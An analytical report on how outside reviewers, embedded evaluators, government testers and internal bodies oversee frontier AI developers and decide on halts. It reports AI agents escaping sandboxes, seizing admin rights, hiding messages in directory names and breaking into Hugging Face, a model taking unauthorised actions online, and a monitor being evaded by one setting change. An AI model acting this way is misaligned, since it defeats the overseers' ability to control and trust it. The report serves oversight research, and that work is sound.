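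METR also objected to how Anthropic had limited its estimate of the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had called this likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR was concerned that the follow-up had put pressure on them. In its later review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

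One practical recommendation from METR concerned Anthropic's monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The monitoring covered about 10% of that use, and METR urged Anthropic to move closer to 100%. If a monitor checks a random 10% of sessions and a model misbehaves in one, there is a 90% chance that session won't be checked. If the model misbehaves in ten sessions, there is still a 35% chance that none of them will be checked.

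Anthropic's private answers sometimes made METR more confident and sometimes less. For example, Anthropic disclosed to METR, but not in the public report, that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

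Anthropic redacted five passages from its public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five redactions were defensible, though it believed Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. None of the redactions strongly affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also veto METR's review but did not. The only change it required was vaguer wording about how the model's scale and training differed from its predecessor's.

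METR admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence about harms that would appear quickly, but much weaker evidence about slow or rare ones. People can greatly overestimate this kind of evidence, as they did with the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. METR therefore could not have been as confident before the release, when a review could have done the most good.

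The terms of outside review can vary widely within a month, as the reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For the section on automated research, METR had extensive private data, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could disclose whether the company had used that right and whether a finding depended heavily on hidden evidence. In that review, which assessed Anthropic's acceleration, the company withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Redaction rights had hardly mattered in March, when the findings were reassuring and depended little on non-public evidence, but they mattered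 far more once METR was investigating whether Anthropic had reached a threshold.

Anthropic also included in the August report a review by Claude, its own model. That may catch errors, but it is not outside scrutiny.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some faults are almost impossible to find by reading documents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The employee found that changing a single software setting made an AI agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitor ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Another bug left the agent's helper programs unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed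 it within 24 hours.

Outside reviewers can have limited access even when they work on site. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They had planned to be there for two days but stayed for six. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

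In October, Anthropic announced broader terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess. Anthropic may require narrow redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier proposed limiting these to material that is commercially or security-sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party. Findings that merely embarrass the company would have to stay in. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

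OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| | DeepMind case review | METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
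| Who arranged it | The reviewers | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and each assessor |
| What they may see | Published documents | The unredacted report and answers to questions | About what an employee sees | Material within the agreed scope |
| Publication | Free to publish | Anthropic could veto | No veto | Independent |
| Redaction or delay | None | Anthropic could redact | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; OpenAI may request delays |
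| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | None |

Anthropic's terms are better for following an unexpected lead, because an evaluator with an employee's access doesn't have to predict where the problem will be. OpenAI's use of four organisations brings a wider range of methods and makes it less likely that all the assessors share a blind spot. But an assessor limited to an agreed scope can miss the worst problem, and "confidential" could cover most of what happens inside an AI company. Delaying findings can also matter as much as redacting them if they concern a model that OpenAI is about to release.

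Under either arrangement, the developer could ignore the findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also places at least two resident inspectors inside each plant it oversees, and the agency can order a shutdown. METR is a nonprofit, and its evaluators' main leverage is publicity.

### Government testers

Government bodies have more standing than a nonprofit, but the two best known in this field, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI, mostly test models. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and AISI is part of the British government's technology department. Both have worked with developers by agreement. They test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether attackers can get around its safeguards.

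Staff at CAISI and AISI can find problems that a company has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer. CAISI could take control of the agent about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. OpenAI had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but it fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse.

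Testers and safety case reviewers check different things. CAISI could have rerun all 16 of DeepMind's scheming tests and confirmed every score without noticing that DeepMind had never defined severe harm. The six reviewers noticed the missing definition, but they could not have found a working jailbreak because they never used the model. A successful attack can refute a claim in a safety case, but a failed one supports only the part of the case that depends on that test, so someone still has to check the rest of the argument.

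Government testing has its own hazards, because testers often need a version of the model without its usual safeguards to measure the worst it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5, running without cyber safeguards and deliberately given internet access, took unauthorised actions online.

Taxpayers fund both bodies, so a developer unhappy with a review cannot cut their funding. But it may be able to deny them access to its next model if that access depends on its consent. Governments also have their own interests in AI, including using the models and seeing domestic companies succeed.

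### How much assurance a review gives

The meaning of "no problems found" depends on whether the reviewer spent three weeks with one model or three years inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make this difference explicit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they should be able to catch | Rough cost |
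|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an outside connection, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, unredacted safety cases, decision records and staff | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set | $1 million or more |
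| 3, high | Years | All models in full, and any system or decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they cannot test. At level 2, they check most or all of a safety case themselves, for example by rerunning some of the company's evaluations and confirming that the model under test is the one in use. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year,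 if serious investment began soon.

By this standard, METR's review of Opus 4.6 falls between the first two levels. METR had confidential documents and Anthropic's answers to its questions, but it had only weeks for the review and took much of the company's account on trust. The DeepMind review doesn't fit on the scale, since the reviewers had no access to the system. METR's new position inside Anthropic could reach level 2 and have some features of level 3, if its access is as broad in practice as it is on paper.

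The scale is useful because it requires auditors to state what they could not have detected. Many of the people who proposed it work at organisations that carry out or promote such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they describe. The scale's levels also combine several things that can vary separately. For example, an auditor could have full access for years and still depend on the company for its income.

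Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate choices and set out seven questions for an embedded assessment: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. Timing is one of the more important questions, because a developer that can decide each time whether to invite a review may do so mainly when it expects good news. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to prepare. Surprise visits, which food and nuclear inspectors already make, show more of how people normally work but are disruptive.

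Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents, because the systems change too fast for occasional reviews. Evaluators would see the same information as the developer's own risk assessors and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive facts, but not facts that are merely unwelcome, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it accepted and explain why it rejected any others.

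A clause could let a developer block publication of a review while disclosing that it took place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would withhold the findings that the public most needs. Disclosing only that a review happened could even be harmful if readers took it as approval.

Current practice falls furthest short on the last of their seven questions. METR's public account of its March work at Anthropic described no formal procedure to follow if the company refused to fix a serious flaw. Charnock and colleagues would send such concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency. An appeal to the board would still leave the decision inside the company, but the directors could not claim to be unaware of the concern.

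### Money, security and too few reviewers

Developers usually pay for the audits they commission. This can influence reviewers even if nobody makes an improper request, because reviewers know who will decide on the next contract. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frightened customers could hurt its other work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

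METR is in a stronger position, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it still needs developers to give it access, and it may hesitate to publish something that would end the relationship. A team that spends years in a company's offices may also come to share the company's assumptions. Financial regulators limit this danger by rotating staff and restricting job moves between regulators and banks. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. AI evaluation has so few experts that strict versions of these rules could leave nobody to do the work.

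Greater independence from the developer can weaken security. Evaluators who use their own computers and networks are harder for the developer to influence, but they also give thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Misconfiguration is also a risk. Three of Anthropic's cyber incidents began in an outside evaluator's environment where the models had been connected to the internet by mistake. Working on site with the developer's equipment reduces these risks but lets the developer see more of what the evaluators are doing.

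The shortage of reviewers makes all of this harder to manage. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated OpenAI's agents and joined the embedded programmes of both companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR can therefore compare several companies and recognise when one is doing unusually badly. But a mistake in its methods could affect the oversight of most leading developers at once, and few other experts could offer a second opinion.

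The DeepMind review gives a rough idea of how many reviewers are needed. Suppose 12 developers each release four models a year, with three safety cases per model. Reviewing those 144 safety cases once, at four person-months each, would occupy 48 people full time for a year, not counting any further review after developers reply to objections. Funding could cover this, since Anthropic's $1 billion alone comes to $200 million a year. It would be harder to find 48 people who understand both safety engineering and frontier models and do not depend on the companies.

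Training more reviewers would also not settle what they should look for. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. Being independent doesn't help an expert tell a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only under observation if nobody yet knows how to do that, though the expert can still reject a developer's claim to have done it.

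For now, the best use of scarce reviewers is probably to put a few inside each leading company and have others with no ties to it check their reasoning. Charnock et al. suggest a modest version, in which colleagues from outside the developer periodically review the findings. Pooled funding would also help, because a developer could no longer punish a critical report by hiring someone else. The developer could still refuse reviewers access unless a law required it, as Illinois will for annual audits from 2028.

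## How a developer decides whether to halt

A handful of people at the company that built the model decide whether to stop a release, following rules the company wrote. METR can publish its objections to a safety case, but it cannot stop the release. The company's rules specify who can order a halt and which activities it would stop, but they are much vaguer about how to treat a risk that nobody can measure well.

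### From the draft to the board

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's policy, their decision on the report also determines whether any development or deployment that depends on it goes ahead.

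Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but the policy gives it no veto over a model. Directors can always overrule or replace a chief executive, but the model may already be in use by the time they read the report. Anthropic also puts some models into internal use between reports, then explains the decision in the next report and considers whether it still looks reasonable.

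Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see the complete report, and all staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted one. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance saw the complete version, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some facts that matter to the risk assessment are very sensitive. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

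Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone they name decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In December 2023, a month after the directors had briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported an early form of the board's power to reverse decisions.

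The committee's power to halt releases survived OpenAI's later restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign scrutinising the restructuring, describes safety and security as the one narrow area where OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept total control. But it also lists the choices employees made around the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. The committee can block a release, but it has little influence over such choices unless it learns of them within hours.

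The advice also depends on whom the assessors report to, because an assessor who reports to the head of safety can deliver bad news more easily than one whose manager has a launch date to meet. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

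Google DeepMind has published the least about its decisions. Under its framework, internal governance bodies judge whether a safety case is adequate before a model that has reached a critical level is released. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. The public rarely learns how a review went or whether it affected the decision to deploy. For example, it is not publicly known whether the safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 affected the decision to deploy that model.

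### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, around the time it paused training of its newest model, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning runs. The guidelines move the decision to an earlier stage. OpenAI describes them as early guidelines and is still putting them in place and working on a framework to codify them. 卜's report in Wallstreetcn covers them in detail.

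The safety case for a training run has to cover three subjects:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools check the training data and the graders. AI agents search for flawed tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. The team also tracks "metagaming", in which a model works out that it is in a test and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security protect the sandboxes and the research systems beneath them, and red teams keep attacking both. OpenAI stores records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal deployment in a form that nobody can alter.
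- **Monitoring.** Monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour with few misses, and staff have a deadline for responding to each urgent alert.

Once the training team has written the case, a member of another team writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to reply. The report resembles the counter-cases that the outside reviewers wrote against DeepMind's scheming case, but the dissenter writes it before the run and can see internal evidence.

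The value of a dissent report depends on its author's willingness to upset colleagues. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. Still, if employees are "left guessing where the line is", as Korbak and colleagues put it, some will write milder dissents than the evidence warrants.

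The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a research vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. This is a change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the safety advisers make recommendations and the chief executive can disagree.

Individual vetoes catch more mistakes and also stop more harmless runs. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is

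1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

If each of the three reviewers also wrongly vetoed 5% of sound cases, together they would block 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of them. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting, because they delay runs, while a disastrous run may be impossible to undo. But the gain from 60% to 94% disappears if all three reviewers rely on the same summary from the same team. The dissent report is therefore useful even if it persuades nobody, because it gives the reviewers a second source.

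OpenAI also wants a training run to stop automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert about it within the deadline. Stopping is the safer default overnight, when staff may miss an alert. But this rule might not have helped with the internet contact of 20 September, when someone began reviewing the alert promptly and the work still continued for hours. To cover such cases, the system would also need a deadline for resolving alerts.

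Another trigger is a discovery that undermines the safety case (a "defeater"), such as a new security flaw. OpenAI calls for a plan to pause every affected run immediately, so that a team doesn't continue relying on an argument it knows is broken. If a model turns out to be misaligned, teams should also be able to trace every later use of it, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence.

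The board's Safety and Security Committee and similar internal bodies get access to the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check the claims. Access lets the committee ask informed questions, but the executives keep the vetoes over training.

The leaders in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. This gives training teams a personal reason to care about safety, but it is a weak incentive against rare disasters. If a careless leader takes a 1% chance of a serious incident on each of four runs a year, there will be no serious incident in about 96% of years (0.99⁴), and in those years the leader's results will look as good as a careful colleague's. Reviewers would have to judge the quality of the decisions as well as their outcomes.

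After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI expects researchers to look for the cause through experiments, such as removing parts of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. Staff receive regular updates and can apply to see the original records and samples of the model's output. The company should tell affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings and remedies once the investigation ends. This would improve future safety cases, because developers could cite past failures instead of imagining them.

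### What the halting clauses cover

A halting clause is a promise to stop or delay some activity if safeguards are not good enough. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies, all of which had conditions for halting both development and deployment. The current policies of the three leading companies differ much more. The table combines OpenAI's framework with its new training guidelines, and Google's 2026 framework with the 2025 rule on internal deployment.

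| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Promises delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | At a critical level, needs an adequate supplemental safety case |
| Internal deployment | The same two scenarios | At Critical, needs sufficient safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans a release | Large deployments of models past the AI research levels need a review |
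| Further training | The same two scenarios | At Critical, needs sufficient safeguards; under the guidelines, any senior reviewer can veto a reinforcement learning run | Acceptable below every critical level; above one, depends on the supplemental case |

OpenAI's clause for High applies to deployment and does not cover the period before it. The company may keep training a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon while it prepares safeguards. This is reasonable for the risk of public misuse, because the public cannot yet reach the model, but less reasonable for the risk of theft or of the model causing harm by itself during a test. The September guidelines narrow this gap because they apply to frontier reinforcement learning runs without requiring a Critical finding.

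Developers are least consistent in how they treat internal deployment, even though a model often has its widest access inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

None of these clauses sets a date or a maximum length for a halt. It lasts until the developer's own decision-makers, who also order the halt, find the safeguards sufficient.

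### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic initially made the clearest promise to halt. It wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In October 2024 Anthropic revised the details but kept what it called its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

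Both versions of Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions. The 2023 version allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. The 2024 version went further and let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

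In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the general promise and made a strong argument for safety at each threshold mostly a recommendation to the whole industry. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but this created no new duty, since any company may stop its own work.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. It had also found lists of required controls too rigid, because nobody knows in detail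 which measures a much more capable model will need. It has replaced the promise with published safety goals, and it grades itself on whether it meets them.

Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it anticipated a conflict between safety and competition. This has some merit, since a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to admit it early, while employees and governments can still respond.

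The critics object that people had already relied on the promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to later temptation. The commenter was replying to an admission that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. On this view, researchers accepted jobs and outsiders withheld criticism partly because of a commitment that the company could later withdraw.

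In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi credits the old policy with several results. It led Anthropic to build the ASL-3 protections and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York then turned the idea of a framework into law. But thezvi argues that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it has now basically given up hard barriers to releasing models in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

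The competitive argument is a serious reason to doubt that unilateral pauses help, but it is a poor reason to trust the policy that replaced them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, even though it is meant to restrain them. The board has to approve a change but only has to consult the trust. The company can therefore remove a commitment by the same process it used to make one, so the 2023 promise never fully bound it.

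### Rivals' conduct as a reason to go ahead

Anthropic's remaining promise depends on its competitors. The company commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past its AI research threshold.

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
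- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

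Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation it used to justify the rewrite and probably the most likely one. It also makes no promise to delay for a model that crosses the biological weapons threshold but not the AI research threshold, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. After Anthropic declared in November that it had met the AI research threshold, the lead scenario depended on whether it had clear evidence that OpenAI and Google were not close behind, which would be hard to find.

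The burden of proof affects whether a developer halts. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, uncertainty about a model's abilities leads to more caution. But in Anthropic's scenarios, uncertainty about competitors releases the company from its promise, and there will usually be a lot of uncertainty because rival developers keep their plans and safeguards secret.

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must judge that doing so adds no meaningful risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Google, as described earlier, may take the abilities of other public models into account when it judges how much risk its own release adds.

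If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The report has to compare the company's models and protections with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also has to acknowledge any significant absolute risk, even when Anthropic's share looks small. The policy gives the trust a say before a risk report is approved only in this case, where the company is most tempted to excuse itself.

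The case for these clauses is strongest when the risk is misuse. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with equally weak filters, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack using one of these models is 1%. If one company halts, most attackers will switch to the other two, so the chance will stay close to 1%. The company that halts will also lose its customers and the income that pays for its safety research.

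But each of the three can truthfully make the same argument. If all of them halted, the risk from their models would fall to almost zero, so their separate judgements that "our release adds little" lead to a result that none of them would defend. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the developer it cites slows this weakening of protections. Two companies that both followed this condition could not keep undercutting each other, but both could still lower their protections towards those of a third company with no such rule.

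The argument works much less well for a model that causes harm by itself. If two companies each run a 1% chance of losing control of a model inside their own data centres, the combined chance is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%.

Here one company's halt removes about half the risk, because a failure at its rival does not make its own model any safer. Anthropic could reply that a halt gives the lead to the more careless company, whose chance of losing control may then rise as it races ahead alone. That is possible, but it is a forecast of another company's behaviour, and a safety case that relies on it should support it with evidence, like any other claim. A developer that cites a rival's weak misuse filters to justify looser containment of its own models is applying the clause to the wrong kind of risk.

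### How the decision rule changes the outcome

Suppose now that the reviewers agree on the evidence and nobody mentions competitors. The developer tolerates at most a 1-in-1,000 chance that a release will cause a catastrophe. Its analysts' best estimate is 1 in 10,000, and they are 95% confident that the risk is no higher than 1 in 500.

The model passes if the decision-makers compare the best estimate of 0.0001 with the tolerance of 0.001, but it fails if they use the upper bound of 0.002. The tests, safeguards and tolerance are the same in both cases, so whether the company halts depends only on which figure they use.

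A third option is to average over everything the analysts think possible. Unlikely high risks then count in proportion to their probability. Suppose the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the risk by equal amounts, with the best estimate in the middle. The upper bound is 20 times the best estimate, which gives a spread of σ = ln 20 / 1.645 ≈ 1.82. The average risk is then

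0.0001 × *e*^(σ²/2) ≈ 0.0005.

| Rule | Risk that counts | Decision at a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 10,000 | Release |
| Average over the uncertainty | About 1 in 1,900 | Release |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 500 | Halt |

The average is about five times the best estimate, so a company that looks only at the best estimate ignores most of the expected harm. On the same assumptions, there is roughly a 10% chance that the true risk exceeds the tolerance. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company meant by "tolerate", which it should have defined before seeing the estimates.

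Using the upper bound has a practical advantage, because it gives a developer whose model fails a reason to gather better evidence. If another month of testing left the best estimate unchanged but lowered the upper bound to 1 in 1,250, the model would pass under all three rules. Under the best-estimate rule, the developer has no reason to pay for that month, because the model already passes and further testing could only block its release.

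An upper bound for a harm that has never happened depends partly on what the analysts can imagine. Cautious analysts could set it so high that no frontier model would ever pass, and a company under pressure could find analysts who would set it lower. The average also depends on the probability distribution the analysts assume, especially at the high end, where there are no data. The average is a sensible guide for a decision the company can reverse, such as a limited release with close monitoring. But the upper bound is safer for an irreversible decision, such as publishing the weights, because the company could not withdraw the model if the estimate proved too low.

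The three companies state their tests in words rather than numbers. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and Google asks whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic explains whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, so the acceptable level of risk can change with the benefits. A valuable enough model could justify a risk of 1 in 500 under this test, although many of the people exposed to that risk would have no say and might gain little. Anthropic's description of the risk from Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible", would fit any of the three figures in the table.

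A tolerance for each release also does not limit the total risk, which grows with the number of releases. If 12 developers each released four models a year, and every model carried exactly the permitted risk of 1 in 1,000, each release would pass its own company's review. But the chance of at least one catastrophe from a year's releases would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁸, or nearly 5%, if the risks were independent.

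## Halts in 2026 and how they were lifted

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back or stopped work on their most capable models in 2026. Each company ordered its own halts, chose the conditions for ending them and judged whether it had met those conditions. A capability threshold triggered only one of the halts in the table, the August halt on OpenAI's Astra work. The others followed an incident, poor results in alignment tests, or a judgement that the company's safeguards needed more work.

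| Halt | Basis | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, February to June | Judgement about cyber misuse | General release | Use by a few cyber-defence partners | General release with stronger cyber safeguards |
| OpenAI research, from July | Hugging Face incident | Frontier model runs that could execute code or reach the internet; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models near deployment | Runs that could do neither | Restarts, one workload at a time |
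| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, to 28 August | Incident, and a judgement about alignment | The run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Restart under new requirements |
| Astra, from 7 August | Capability threshold | Astra work below a new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Limited release on 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | Planned October release | OpenAI's existing models | Replacement by GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
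| Next Claude model, November | Judgement about security and alignment | Pre-training | Smaller-scale research; all current models | Planned start in January |

### Claude Mythos, February to June

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei gave these dates in October, while defending the company against a critic. Amodei said Anthropic made the general release when it had stronger cyber safeguards.

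Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the delay was a judgement call. The condition for ending it, "stronger safeguards", was also too vague for outsiders to tell whether to expect a release in April or in December.

Restricting a model to defenders gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool, but that time runs out when another developer catches up. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So the advantage lasted about eight months, and Anthropic restricted the model to defenders for half of that time. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible, though he was arguing at the time that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety.

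### The Hugging Face incident and a restart that failed

OpenAI restarted work twice in the summer of 2026 after its models had misbehaved, and the first restart failed almost immediately.

The problems began during training runs in May and June. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the service to reach the internet. By late June, agents had administrator rights on the service, and on 4 July they crashed it by overloading it.

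OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, which also wiped the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and were using directory names to leave each other messages. Most of these agents were copies of Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs only on 19 July, when a security alert led it to investigate.

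OpenAI had repaired the flaws that the agents used, but that wasn't enough to justify restarting them because they were still inclined to look for more. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, so they treated the problem as an ordinary security failure.

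### OpenAI's longer halt, July to August

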